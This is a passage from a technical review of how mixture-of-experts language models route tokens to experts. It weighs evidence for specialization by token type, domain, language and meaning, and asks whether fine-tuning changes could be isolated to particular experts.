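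Herbst and colleagues studied what experts add to the residual stream, which is more informative than what they receive. In OLMoE's layer 1, one expert responds to pieces of chemical words, such as the "amine" in "glutamine", and makes likely continuations of rare chemical terms more probable. Some middle-layer experts similarly make likely continuations more probable after "and", "or" and "but". These experts perform operations on text that are useful in any subject where the relevant construction appears.

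In the most direct update of the Mixtral analysis, Lasy and colleagues ran about 10 million tokens from 16 subsets of The Pile through gpt-oss-20b. For each expert, they divided a subset's share of the expert's tokens by its share of all tokens, so a value of 1 means no specialization in that subset. At an early, a middle and a late layer, the values clustered tightly around 1. Only a few experts had much higher values for particular subsets, such as code from GitHub.

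Lasy and colleagues also tested how well token identity alone predicts expert choice. They predicted that each token would go to the experts its type had most often gone to, and scored the predictions by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both wrong guesses and missed experts. Naming every expert for every token would score about 0.22 in a layer that uses an eighth of its experts per token. In gpt-oss-20b, the token-based predictions scored 0.47 in layer 4, 0.30 in layer 12 and 0.37 in layer 20. Adding the preceding token raised the layer 12 score only to 0.36, while a predictor that used features of the hidden state reached 0.73. In layer 11 of OLMoE, the token-based predictions scored 0.56 and the hidden-state predictor 0.74. Token identity therefore accounts for a good deal of routing in OLMoE but very little in the middle of gpt-oss-20b, so routing can be nearly independent of a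 text's source without being determined by the token.

### How the measures favor token type

Some of this evidence would look the same even if experts did specialize by subject. A router chooses experts for each token, and each token has its own part of speech, but these studies assign subject by the whole text, so they count every comma in a medical article as a medical token. Much of any text consists of commas, articles, prepositions and word endings that are the same across subjects.

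In a hypothetical case, a corpus covers ten subjects equally and a model has ten experts, with one active per token. In each text, 70 percent of tokens are common words and punctuation, which the router spreads evenly over the experts regardless of subject. The other 30 percent are subject words, and the router sends all medical words to expert 1, all legal words to expert 2, and so on. Out of 100 tokens from each subject, expert 1 processes 37 medical tokens and 7 from each of the other nine subjects, 100 in all. Medicine makes up 37 percent of its tokens and 10 percent of the corpus, a ratio of 3.7. An expert that processed only medical text would have a ratio of 10.

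Counting tokens can therefore make perfect sorting of subject words look moderate, but it cannot lower the ratio to 1, so the values near 1 in gpt-oss-20b need a further explanation. The router may spread each source's subject words over many experts, or The Pile's subsets may represent subjects poorly, since a source such as Wikipedia covers all of them. In the comparison described earlier, Zhou and colleagues avoided the dilution from counting tokens by using the same token types across subjects, and most of the difference between subjects remained.

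### Whether Mixtral is representative

The Mixtral result has been influential in this debate, but it may be a special case. Wang and colleagues conjecture that its weak specialization is "likely a consequence of sparse upcycling", which means initializing a mixture-of-experts model with copies of one dense network. If all eight experts began as the same feed-forward network, the router's choice among them would at first have made no difference to the output. Xue and colleagues had already suggested this explanation in 2024, based on a social media post about Mixtral's origins. They had found that Mixtral's routing depended much less on token identity than routing in their own model or DeepSeekMoE.

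*Drop-Upcycling* (2025) makes the mechanism plausible. Its models had eight experts per layer, and when the experts began as plain copies of a dense network, they showed no clear preference for any domain in any of 24 layers. The paper proposes re-initializing part of each copy, and reports that routing was then domain-specific through much of the network. Copying can therefore produce what Jiang and colleagues saw, but this doesn't show that it did so in Mixtral. Even if it did, the broader finding would stand, because Xue and colleagues trained their model from scratch and also saw little subject specialization.

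### What syntactic experts would mean for isolation

If a layer has an expert for verbs, fine-tuning on medical consultations changes that expert, which also runs on the verbs in contracts, tax questions and bug reports. The same applies to punctuation. In one layer of Phi-3.5-MoE, two of the 16 experts handled 85 percent of the punctuation in Antoine and colleagues' sentences. If fine-tuning changed those two experts, they would still process most of the punctuation in any ordinary English text. A behavior that depended on them would be localized in two experts, but the router would not isolate it to one domain.

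The verb expert could learn to behave differently only in medical text, because it reads the whole hidden state, which in later layers also reflects the subject matter. But if the training set contains only medical text, no example penalizes the expert for changing its treatment of verbs in contracts, so training does little to teach the restriction.

Routing by token type could still provide some separation between subjects, because some token types are more common in some subjects than in others. A change confined to the OpenMoE expert that favors "=" and the newline would affect code and mathematics more than novels, though it would also affect line breaks in poems. In a multilingual model whose early and late layers separate languages, a behavior taught in Finnish might carry over to English less if it depended on experts in those layers rather than in the middle layers.

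An expert can also have unrelated roles. Lasy and colleagues describe one that is active on both "C/C++ preprocessor directives" and "spices and herbs". They also point out that an expert that often runs on Spanish will have many other roles, with Spanish a small part of its work. Fine-tuning on recipes could therefore change an expert that the model also uses for C programs.

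## Evidence that experts specialize by domain and meaning

Counts of tokens by source show almost no subject specialization in Mixtral, but they look quite different in OLMoE. Muennighoff and colleagues ran text from several sources through both models and calculated what share of each source's tokens each expert processes:

$$S(e, D) = \frac{N_{e,D}}{N_D}$$

Here $N_D$ is the number of tokens from source $D$, and $N_{e,D}$ is how many of them the router sends to expert $e$. If routing did not depend on the source, each OLMoE expert would receive 12.5 percent of every source's tokens, and each Mixtral expert would receive 25 percent. Mixtral's experts received close to this even share for all sources and layers. Many OLMoE experts processed far more or far less than an even share of particular sources. In the most extreme case, one first-layer expert processed nearly 100 percent of the tokens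 from arXiv, an archive of scientific papers. OLMoE used its experts much more evenly on C4, a general web crawl.

The figure of nearly 100 percent is the share of arXiv tokens that this expert processes, so the expert may still work mostly on other text. Suppose that arXiv makes up 1 percent of all text and that the expert, with the load balanced across experts, processes 12.5 percent of all tokens. Even if it receives every arXiv token, those are only 8 percent of the tokens it processes. Scientific papers depend heavily on this expert, but fine-tuning that changed it would affect a good deal of other text too.

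Some of these preferences come from vocabulary. One expert in OLMoE's seventh layer is the router's top choice for 91 percent of occurrences of "brother" and 72 percent of "father", and it is also among the three experts in that layer that process the most book text. The expert for units such as "GHz" runs often on arXiv and rarely on books. Muennighoff and colleagues conclude that specialization by domain and by vocabulary are closely linked, because each source has its own mix of words. Vocabulary explains the first-layer expert less convincingly. Scientific papers contain many commas and words such as "the", but an expert that took those tokens from every source would also process a very large share of C4. Even in the first layer, the router probably responds to something in the surrounding text, perhaps its markup.

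Other models fall between Mixtral and OLMoE. *MoE Lens* (Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) applied the same measure to DeepSeekMoE, where each expert would process 9.4 percent of tokens if routing were even. On English books, French reading questions and school mathematics, only a few experts ran far more often than that, and most showed little preference for any domain.

The routing rule may also matter. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found so little specialization because the balancing loss keeps experts from specializing. *ReMoE* (2024) compared two small models with eight experts per layer on six text sources. With ordinary routing, most experts received roughly equal shares of every source. The other model used a function that sets low scores to zero, so the number of active experts could vary by token. In its middle layer, one expert processed more than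 half of the tokens from arXiv, GitHub and the question-and-answer site StackExchange, and far fewer from the other sources. Those first three sources all contain a lot of code or markup, so this expert could be responding to the form of the text rather than its subject.

### The same word in different senses

Sources differ in vocabulary and format as well as subject. In *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025), Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues tried to test meaning alone. They studied six models. The largest, DeepSeek-R1, is a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. It activates 8 of 256 routed experts per token, plus a shared expert.

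One experiment used 1,000 pairs of sentences that contain the same word, either in the same sense or in different senses. For example, "carry" has different senses in "carry camping gear" and "sound carries over water." Each prompt asked the model to define the word in its context, then began the answer with a stock phrase that repeated the word. The wording just before the repeated word was therefore nearly constant, and only the earlier sentence differed. For each layer, the researchers counted how many experts the two prompts in a pair shared.

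The other experiment changed one word and kept the rest of the sentence the same. In "My last show was glorious!", it replaced "glorious" with either "splendid", which means nearly the same, or "notable", which does not.

Two random selections of $k$ experts from $N$ share $k^2/N$ experts on average, so Olson and colleagues corrected the number of shared experts $o$ for chance:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{o - k^2/N}{k - k^2/N}$$

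A score of 0 means the overlap expected by chance, and 1 means identical selections. For DeepSeek-R1, $k^2/N$ is 0.25, so sharing five of eight experts gives a score of $(5 - 0.25)/(8 - 0.25) = 0.61$.

In all six models, overlap was higher when the word kept its sense ($p < 0.001$) and when the substitute was a near-synonym ($p < 0.0001$). The differences were greatest in the middle layers, and DeepSeek-R1 had the clearest pattern.

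The effects are small, though. Olson and colleagues give the sizes only in a plot, where the overlap in experts differs by at most about 0.06 between same-meaning and different-meaning pairs. For DeepSeek-R1, that would be $0.06 \times 7.75 \approx 0.47$ experts out of eight. A thousand pairs is enough to make a difference of that size statistically significant. The overlaps are several times larger than this difference, so a word mostly keeps its experts when its sense changes.

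Even this small effect may not be entirely due to word sense. Two sentences that use "carry" in the same sense probably also have more similar subjects, so the router may be responding to the subject. The substitution experiment avoids this problem because the rest of the sentence stays the same. Together, the results support the milder claim that a word's meaning is one influence on routing, as one would expect if routing follows hidden states.

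Olson and colleagues also looked for experts associated with ways of reasoning, which are closer to dispositions than word senses are. They recorded DeepSeek-R1's seventh-layer hidden states while it worked on a simulated science task, then trained a sparse autoencoder on them, a network that breaks each hidden state into a few active features out of thousands. One feature was active on "Wait", "probably", "bet" and "attempt", which suggests doubt about the current plan, and the router sent these tokens largely to the same few experts. But two of those experts, numbers 81 and 89, also ran often on "reactor" and "microscope", objects in the task. The researchers picked these examples by hand from a single task and layer, so the evidence is only suggestive.

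Olson and colleagues found that the effect of meaning on routing tends to grow with model size, although Llama-4-Scout has a strong effect for its size. *Investigating Expert Semantic Specialization in Mixture-of-Expert Models* (ICML 2026) introduces a Semantic Specialization Index, which uses sparse autoencoder features to score how far experts specialize by meaning. The index did not rise steadily during training or keep increasing with model quality.

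### Making one expert count for more

All of this evidence is about which experts run. In *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, Do, Le and Tran (2026) changed the routing. They looked for experts that matter to a subject, increased their weight, and checked whether the model answered more questions correctly.

Their method begins by splitting the tokens of a subject's questions into important and common ones. A token is important if the model's prediction loss responds strongly to small changes in the token's input vector. The researchers set the cutoff so that between 15 and 50 percent of tokens count as important. Each expert $e$ then gets a score for the domain $D$:

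$$g(e) = P(e \mid D)\,\big[P(\text{important} \mid e) - P(\text{common} \mid e)\big]$$

The first factor is how often the expert runs on the domain's tokens. The bracket is the important share of those tokens minus the common share. An expert that runs on 20 percent of mathematics tokens, of which 70 percent are important, scores $0.2 \times (0.7 - 0.3) = 0.08$. An expert that runs on 5 percent, of which 90 percent are important, scores 0.04.

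In their main test, Do and colleagues used ten models with 3.8 to 120 billion parameters, including OLMoE, gpt-oss-20b and several versions of Qwen3. They sampled 10 percent of the mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice benchmark, found the highest-scoring expert in each model, and tripled its routing weight. All ten models improved, by 3 to 45 percent. In a larger test that amplified more experts, gpt-oss-120b's score rose from 50.2 to 79.2 percent in chemistry but only from 82.4 to 82.6 percent in physics.

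Do and colleagues conclude that domain-specific experts exist. Their result shows that changing one expert's weight can have a large effect, which is remarkable in a model with hundreds or thousands of experts. But it is much weaker evidence that the expert specializes in mathematics.

The score compares important and common tokens only within mathematics questions, so an expert that specializes in mathematics gets the same score as one that is just as active on important tokens in law or history. Important tokens also need not be mathematical, since a word like "not" can greatly change a prediction in any subject.

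The accuracy tests also don't show that the gain stays within a subject. The paper's "non-target domains" are other benchmarks in the same sciences and in mathematics, so they show that the gain carries over to new questions. The main experiments also don't compare the chosen expert with a random one or one that is activated as often. The amplified expert might improve reasoning of any kind. In the paper's example, gpt-oss-20b got a competition problem wrong after more than 20 numerical guesses. With amplification, it guessed an integer answer, checked it and got it right, which looks more like a change of method than new mathematical knowledge.

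Do and colleagues' tests of their settings give further reason for doubt. They varied the factor applied to 20 chosen experts in gpt-oss-20b and measured accuracy on biology questions:

| Factor | Accuracy in biology |
|---|---|
| No change | 76.4% |
| 0.1 | 77.0% |
| 0.5 | 76.3% |
| 5 | 78.7% |
| 10 | 77.0% |
| 50 | 68.0% |

Reducing these experts to a tenth of their weight did not hurt accuracy, although it should have if they held knowledge that biology questions need. This is not conclusive, because the paper allows the factor to apply to either the routing weights or the router's raw scores, and multiplying a negative score by 0.1 raises it. But amplification did not reliably help either. Amplifying only the top 5 or top 10 experts lowered accuracy to about 73 percent, and the 78.7 percent in the table is the best of several settings on the same benchmark.

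A better test would amplify the mathematics expert and measure accuracy in law and history as well as mathematics, then repeat this with another expert from the same layer that is activated equally often. If amplifying the mathematics expert improved accuracy only in mathematics, that would be evidence of a domain-specific effect, but it would not show that the expert is active only on mathematics.

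### The standing committee

Some experts are active in every subject, and *The Illusion of Specialization* named them the standing committee. The study sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, into nine groups such as mathematics, biology and medicine, humanities, and business and law. It then averaged each expert's routing weight over the questions in each group for OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

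An expert becomes a candidate for a layer's committee if it ranks among the top $k$ in more than 80 percent of the groups, or at least eight of nine. A candidate joins the committee unless another candidate both ranks higher on average and varies less in rank between groups.

| Model | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite (64 experts) | 4 experts, 66.3% | 3 experts, 60.7% | 4 experts, 70.5% |
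| OLMoE (64 experts) | 3 experts, 43.9% | 2 experts, 29.7% | 3 experts, 44.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (128 experts) | 4 experts, 54.0% | 5 experts, 67.0% | 3 experts, 50.9% |

The percentages are the committee's share of the layer's routing weight. DeepSeek-V2-Lite had such a committee even though its two shared experts might have made one unnecessary. The top experts for any two subject groups also overlapped heavily, by about 0.87 on average in each model (the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either set). For sets of eight, that means about 7.4 experts in common. The lowest overlap, in Qwen3-30B-A3B, was 0.53.

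The difference between these figures and OLMoE's strong preferences by source may come from where the study measured routing. By default, it used only the last token of each prompt. Multiple-choice prompts often end the same way whatever their subject, and similar hidden states lead to similar sets of experts. The experts active just before the answer may therefore be the same for chemistry and law, even if those active during the questions differ. This would also explain how two of OLMoE's 64 experts can take 30 percent of the weight even though the model uses its experts fairly evenly over web text as a whole. The study also includes some results on web text, but its main evidence comes from one position in one kind of prompt.

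Committee membership also depends on how many experts the model activates. When the researchers reduced OLMoE's active experts from 8 to 6, only 39 percent of the original committee members remained, and with 4 active experts, 17 percent did.

Committee experts matter to the model, though. When the researchers suppressed the committee in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the share of correct answers fell from 39 percent to 12, 9 or 3 percent, depending on the layer, and the model gave no answer about a third of the time. The researchers acknowledge that they did not compare this with suppressing other experts. Since the committee in this model holds 60 to 70 percent of a layer's weight, some damage was to be expected.

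The paper also claims, based on a small qualitative analysis, that experts outside the committee carry the domain knowledge. Words such as "Which" and "Suppose", question marks, and "the" and "in" kept activating the same committee experts across subjects, while chemical symbols, biomedical identifiers and financial jargon were spread over many experts. But the analysis recorded a link only when a token repeatedly activated an expert in at least three of the nine groups. Chemical symbols seldom appear in that many groups, so the test was unlikely to find a stable expert for such terms even if one existed. It is plausible that experts outside the committee hold subject knowledge, particularly since OLMoE has experts for scientific papers and family words, but this study doesn't establish it.

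### Language

The strongest separation in ordinary pretrained models is between natural languages. An early paper, *OpenMoE*, found fairly clear specialization for them but no significant specialization for programming languages, even rare ones.

*Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* studied ten languages in Qwen3-30B-A3B using Belebele, a set of 900 reading-comprehension questions that are the same in every language. For each language, the study took the 15 most-used experts in each layer. It called an expert exclusive to a language if that language accounted for more than 40 percent of the expert's use, with all ten languages weighted equally. This is a strong preference, since an even split would be 10 percent, but the other nine languages can still account for more than half of an exclusive expert's use. Exclusive experts were common in early and late layers and rare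 in the middle. The paper is inconsistent about which languages have the most exclusive experts. According to the main text, they are English and Chinese, but according to the appendix, they are languages with little training data, such as Swahili and Bengali.

The researchers then stopped the router from selecting a language's exclusive experts in five layers at a time and tested the model on mathematics problems in that language. They measured accuracy and how often the answer was in the right language.

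| Language | Accuracy, unchanged | Accuracy, early layers blocked | Right language, unchanged | Right language, late layers blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 84.8% | 53.6% | 97.6% | 24.8% |
| Swahili | 54.8% | 6.8% | 90.8% | 85.6% |
| French | 86.4% | 87.2% | 88.0% | 3.6% |
| English | 92.8% | 92.0% | 98.8% | 98.8% |

Without a few late-layer experts, the model still solved the French problems about as well but almost never answered consistently in French. This is unusually good evidence that a behavior, answering in French, depends on identifiable experts. Blocking the middle-layer experts had little effect on any language except Swahili, which lost 6.8 points.

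Blocking one language's early experts mostly affected that language and lowered accuracy in the others by about a point on average. Blocking the early Bengali experts, however, cut accuracy in Swahili from 54.8 to 34.4 percent, although the two languages are unrelated and use different scripts.

Fine-tuning on Bengali can affect English even if the model handles English well without the experts that the fine-tuning changes. When an expert is removed, the router picks the next one, and performance on English may not suffer. An expert changed by fine-tuning stays in place, however, and applies what it learned to any English token routed to it.

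### Preference and exclusive use

In these studies, "specialized" nearly always means that an expert is used more than some average for certain inputs. For OLMoE the average is an even split over the experts, and for Qwen3-30B-A3B it is the expert's use across ten languages. Do and colleagues make no comparison between domains. None of these studies shows exclusive use, a much stronger property in which an expert runs on only one domain.

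An expert that strongly prefers one domain isolates behavior much less than an expert that runs only on that domain. Suppose an expert runs on 40 percent of medical tokens and 10 percent of all other tokens. An exclusive medical expert would never run on a 500-token contract, but this one would run about 50 times, giving a change it learned from medical consultations about 50 chances to influence the text.

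Domain specialization partly meets the first condition for isolation, that the router send the training texts to different experts than other texts. It comes closest for sources and languages with distinctive surface features, such as scientific papers, code and Bengali, and hardly meets the condition for experts on a standing committee. The second condition is that the changed weights are in experts that other texts do not use. These studies cannot show whether it holds, because they examine routing and not fine-tuning updates.

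## Specialization in units smaller and larger than one expert

Evidence that an expert specializes by token type and evidence that it specializes by domain can both be right. For example, mathematics papers are full of LaTeX, a markup language in which many commands end with a closing brace. If an expert supplied those braces, a researcher counting token types would class it as a punctuation expert, while one counting sources would find that it favors arXiv and class it as a domain expert.

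Two studies from 2026 examine single experts. Herbst and colleagues look for functions narrower than a domain, and Lasy and colleagues argue that one expert has several unrelated functions. In two other studies from that year, Ye and colleagues follow a token's sequence of experts through the layers, and Zhou and colleagues study the neurons inside experts.

### Task experts

In OLMoE's last layer, expert 17 is active inside LaTeX formatting commands and makes closing braces more probable. Herbst and colleagues call this a task expert, meaning that it performs a specific operation, perhaps only in one kind of text. It works in mathematical text but does not contribute mathematical content. Expert 3 in layer 4 is closer to a domain expert. It is mostly active in patents and legal documents, where it makes words such as "patents", "applications" and "inventor" more probable. Even so, predicting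 typical patent wording is a much narrower role than handling law in general. Some roles are narrower still. One expert in layer 44 of Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to the administrative geography of Iran, and one in OLMoE completes rules from role-playing games, such as "Damage Reduction" after "DR".

Herbst and colleagues found these roles by labelling every expert in eight layers of OLMoE and in three layers each of Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. The language model Gemini 3 Flash Preview wrote and checked the labels:

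1. For each expert, they scored passages from The Pile by the expert's largest single contribution to the residual stream (the size of its output times its routing weight).
2. They gave Gemini the 20 highest-scoring passages, along with the three tokens that the expert promoted most at its peaks, and asked for a one-sentence description.
3. They gave Gemini ten passages where the expert was active and ten where other experts in the layer were, and asked which ones fit the description.

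Most experts had F1 scores above 0.8, and those in Qwen3-30B-A3B often scored above 0.9. But Lasy and colleagues point out that answering "yes" to all twenty passages would score 0.67. The labels also describe only the 20 passages that activate an expert most strongly. An average OLMoE expert processes one token in eight, so we can infer little from those passages about the rest of what it processes.

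Lasy and colleagues therefore gave the labelling method a harder test, using 15 passages in which the router selected the expert at least once and 85 in which it never did. Always answering "yes" scores 0.26 on this test. The descriptions scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE. On OLMoE, looking up each expert's 100 most frequent tokens scored higher, at 0.34. The descriptions of 19 percent of OLMoE's experts were so narrow that they scored zero.

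Herbst and colleagues also checked whether the labels predict what an expert does in new sentences. For 30 randomly chosen OLMoE experts, Gemini used each label to write 20 test cases, each with a trigger word, where the expert should run, and a target word, which it should promote. In "the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". In most cases the expert was among the eight experts in its layer that contributed most to the target. In 80 percent of cases, the router did not select the expert on control sentences written for other experts.

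The 80 percent figure for control sentences is weaker evidence than it seems. OLMoE selects 8 of 64 experts for each token, so the average expert is not selected for 87.5 percent of tokens. If the test examined only one token per control sentence, 80 percent is no better than chance. The matching sentences are more convincing. Ranking in the top eight means little more than that the expert ran, but by chance the router would select a given expert for only one trigger in eight. The labels do predict routing, at least in sentences written to fit them.

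### Broad topics or narrow ones

To measure how narrow the roles are without relying on labels, Herbst and colleagues grouped the model's vocabulary into clusters of related tokens, using the vectors that turn the final hidden state into predictions. They made 10 clusters, then 50, 100, 1,000 and 5,000. For each expert they compared the mix of clusters that it promotes, $p$, with the layer's average mix, $q$, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

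$$\mathrm{JSD}(p, q) = \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac12 (p + q)$$

The score is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with nothing in common. In OLMoE's late layers, scores rose sharply, and they were much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. Herbst and colleagues conclude that late experts specialize in narrow tasks.

A hypothetical case shows why the number of clusters matters. Suppose the layer as a whole promotes all clusters equally, and each of the 10 broad clusters consists of 500 narrow ones.

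| What the expert promotes | Score with 10 clusters | Score with 5,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in one broad cluster, evenly | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| A single narrow cluster | 0.76 | 1.00 |

A pure domain expert gets the same score with broad or narrow clusters, while a brace expert scores higher with narrow ones. But the narrow clusters here nest inside the broad ones, and merging them can never raise the divergence. The score for 5,000 clusters was therefore almost certain to be higher, and only the size of the gap is informative. A biology expert that promoted "cell" and "gene" more than other biological words would also produce a gap, so the result rules out experts that treat a whole domain evenly but not domain experts that favor parts of it.

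Experts became more specialized in what they promote late in the network, but the text the router sends them became more specialized earlier, once near the start and again in the middle layers. Herbst and colleagues infer that late experts take in fairly general text and affect the output in a precise way. An expert with such a narrow effect could still run on all kinds of text.

### Several unrelated jobs in one expert

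A layer has at most a few hundred experts, but text contains thousands of narrow categories, such as anatomy, diseases and surgical procedures. Lasy and colleagues call these micro-domains. Each expert must therefore handle several, and two hypotheses differ on which ones share an expert. Under the Domain Specialisation Hypothesis, an expert handles related micro-domains, so one expert might handle all three medical ones. Under the Superposed Specialisation Hypothesis, an expert handles unrelated ones.

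Lasy and colleagues give a reason to expect the second idea to hold, besides the argument about load balancing and small batches. Jobs that the model often has to do at the same time interfere with each other if they share weights. Jobs that rarely coincide, such as treating bruises and describing circuits, can share an expert with little interference.

The two hypotheses make different predictions about the features of the hidden state that lead the router to select an expert. If the first is right, these features should all concern one subject. If the second is right, they should concern many. To find them, Lasy and colleagues used sparse autoencoders and measured how much each feature contributes to an expert's selection margin:

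$$m_e = g_e - \tau_e$$

Here $g_e$ is the expert's score, and $\tau_e$ is the $k$-th highest score among the other experts, which $e$ must beat to run. In the example from the first section, "dose" has the hidden state $(2, 1, -1)$ and expert 1 scores 1.5. The second-highest score among the other experts is 0.5, so the margin is 1. Suppose the autoencoder finds a "medicine" feature that adds $(2, 0, 0)$ to this hidden state. Without it, expert 1 would score −0.5 and the router would drop the expert. The margin would fall from 1 to −1, so the feature contributes 2 to the margin.

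Lasy and colleagues estimated these contributions from gradients, assigned each feature to at most one expert, and kept each expert's 20 most important features. A language model described every feature. The researchers then grouped the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters and counted how many clusters each expert's 20 features fell into.

| | Average number of clusters |
|---|---|
| One coherent domain per expert | 1 |
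| OLMoE, layer 15 | 10.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b, layer 20 | 11.3 |
| Random assignment | 16.6 |

An expert's features are more coherent than a random collection, but they are far from sharing one subject. In layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, the features for expert 2 include words for injuries ("bruised", "blister"), punctuation in code and legal citations, the ends of brand names, and electronic components such as "diode" and "resistor".

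The domain hypothesis doesn't require a value of exactly 1, because with 50 clusters, medicine alone could easily occupy three or four. The count also treats all 20 features alike, so an expert with 90 percent of its tokens in one job and the rest spread over ten others could score 11. The experiment makes it very likely that experts have many jobs, but it doesn't show whether one job dominates.

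### Paths through many layers

If an expert has unrelated functions, knowing that a token went to it reveals little about the token. Ye and colleagues found more order in a token's path, the list of its top-ranked experts layer by layer. They plotted 500 paths of the colon through the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Some colons marked a type in Python code (as in "a: int"), some introduced a list, and some separated hours from minutes. The paths formed visibly different bundles for the three uses.

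Their explanation is that each layer's router reads a small part of the hidden state, and that this part changes substantially from one layer to the next. Each router sorts tokens coarsely, using different criteria from the router before it. Two tokens that share experts in nine consecutive layers probably have a lot in common, even though sharing a single expert may indicate little similarity. Tokens that took identical paths through layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b formed groups that crossed languages. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning, and another contained "cholesterol", "sugar" and the Spanish "grasa" (fat).

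The colon experiment doesn't separate the colon's role from the surrounding text. Its samples, written by language models, put one role in code and the others in instructions, schedules and server logs, so the paths could reflect the kind of text. Comparing a type annotation with a Python dictionary entry would be a better test, since both colons occur in code. The groups in gpt-oss-20b are also less surprising than they look. Nine layers with 32 experts each allow $32^9$, or about 35 trillion, paths, and the dataset had about 10 million tokens, so tokens that share a path must have very similar hidden states.

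Ye and colleagues also clustered tokens in three ways, using the part of the hidden state that can affect the router's choice, the part that cannot, and the whole state. In samples of ten tokens per cluster, clusters from the first part contained 4.3 different token types on average, compared with 1.1 for the second part and 1.4 for the whole state. The part that affects routing therefore appears to group different words that serve the same function.

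Paths help to interpret a model, but they don't isolate behaviors, because fine-tuning changes the weights of experts, and each expert lies on an enormous number of paths. A token's path does determine how many changed experts it passes through. For example, if fine-tuning on type annotations changed one expert in each of the 48 layers, the colon in "09:30" might pass through 12 of those 48 experts.

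### Neurons inside shared experts

Some evidence suggests that the neurons within an expert are simpler than the expert. Herbst and colleagues trained probes to detect 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of code, from a limited number of neurons. In mixture-of-experts models, a probe on one neuron often did nearly as well as a probe on 64. Dense models needed more neurons, and the advantage was larger in models with sparser routing. But the comparison somewhat favors mixture-of-experts models because it uses the best result from the whole model. In OLMoE that is the best of 1,024 experts, while a dense model has only one feed-forward network per layer.

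Zhou and colleagues asked which neurons matter for a domain. In their importance score for neuron $i$ of an expert, $a_{i,t}$ is the neuron's activation on token $t$, $s_t$ is the expert's routing weight there (zero if the expert does not run), and $w_i$ is the vector that the neuron adds to the output per unit of activation:

$$I_i = \|w_i\| \sqrt{\sum_t (s_t \, a_{i,t})^2}$$

A neuron with $\|w_i\| = 3$, activations of 2 and 1 on two tokens, and routing weights of 0.5 and 0.4 scores $3\sqrt{1 + 0.16} = 3.23$. A neuron can score high because it responds strongly, because its expert runs often on that domain, or both.

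The study used nine groups of text: chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese, each as free text and as multiple-choice questions, plus code. For each group, it selected the 6.25 percent of neurons with the highest scores in each layer. Two separate samples from the same group shared 58 to 74 percent of these neurons, depending on the model, while samples from different groups shared 15 to 24 percent. Randomly chosen sets of the same size would share about 6 percent.

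Part of this difference could come from vocabulary, so Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison on only the 6 to 11 token types per model that occur in every sample of every group.

| Model | Same domain, all tokens | Different domains, all tokens | Same domain, shared types | Different domains, shared types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 66.1% | 16.3% | 71.7% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 66.2% | 19.5% | 72.7% | 30.5% |
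| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66.4% | 19.3% | 72.8% | 30.1% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 69.7% | 18.7% | 75.0% | 33.0% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 57.8% | 15.2% | 73.6% | 36.3% |
| OLMoE | 74.3% | 23.7% | 85.7% | 48.2% |

Token identity matters most in OLMoE, where the overlap between domains doubles from 23.68 to 48.24 percent. A token that occurs in every domain evidently uses many of the same neurons in all of them. But if token identity were the whole explanation, the overlap between domains would have risen to about 85.7 percent, the level within a domain. Differences in vocabulary account for only about a quarter of the original gap, and the rest comes from the context in which a token appears. The tokens that appear in Chinese prose, code and medical questions alike are probably punctuation and the like, so the test doesn't measure the effect of subject words.

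This study also uses "domain" broadly. Free text and multiple-choice questions in the same category shared only 35 percent of their top neurons on average (over several set sizes), so a text's format matters as well as its subject.

The neurons important to a domain are concentrated in some experts, but those experts also run on text from other domains. Zhou and colleagues called an expert enriched for a domain if it held a disproportionate share of the neurons that ranked among the most important for that domain only. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the enriched experts for a domain were on average 16 percent of a layer's experts and held 83 percent of those neurons. They received 40 percent of the layer's expert selections on text from their own domain and 14 percent on text from the others, so they ran on other domains nearly as often as the average expert did.

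Domains also use different neurons within the experts they share. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the overlap between domains was 16 percent, but it could have reached 29 percent if every domain ranked the neurons inside an expert in the same order.

### Where the accounts still conflict

The accounts agree that whole-domain experts are at best rare, but they disagree about how consistent a single expert is across tokens. Herbst and colleagues usually describe an expert by one narrow job, while Lasy and colleagues' description of an expert often lists several unrelated jobs. Ye and colleagues argue that the natural unit to interpret is the path, not the expert. The first two accounts differ partly because they sample different tokens. Herbst and colleagues look at the tokens where an expert contributes most, and Lasy and colleagues look at all the tokens the router sends it. An expert could contribute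 most when closing braces and a little to many other things the rest of the time. Measuring how much of an expert's total contribution comes from tokens that fit its label would settle the matter. If most of it does, Herbst and colleagues' description is fair even though it predicts routing badly.

The wider view is safer for judging isolation. Fine-tuning changes what an expert outputs, so an expert that contributed little to unrelated text before fine-tuning may contribute more afterward.

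It is also unclear how much routing depends on token identity. Ye and colleagues found that in the middle layers, the part of the hidden state that the router uses contains little information about which token is being processed. Yet Lasy and colleagues could predict expert choice moderately well from the token alone in layer 11 of OLMoE's 16 layers. Both findings could hold if the router responds to a token's function, since a word like "because" has much the same function wherever it occurs.

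A third tension is that, across the six models Zhou and colleagues studied, 13 to 23 percent of experts hold 66 to 83 percent of a domain's exclusive neurons. One would not expect this if experts mainly collected jobs that rarely coincide. Some related jobs evidently do share experts, which fits Lasy and colleagues' own result that experts are more coherent than chance. Lasy and colleagues also found that routing in gpt-oss-20b barely varies between subsets of The Pile, but this is harder to compare because Zhou and colleagues did not study that model and their groups differ in language and format as well as subject.

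### Changing a whole expert or some of its neurons

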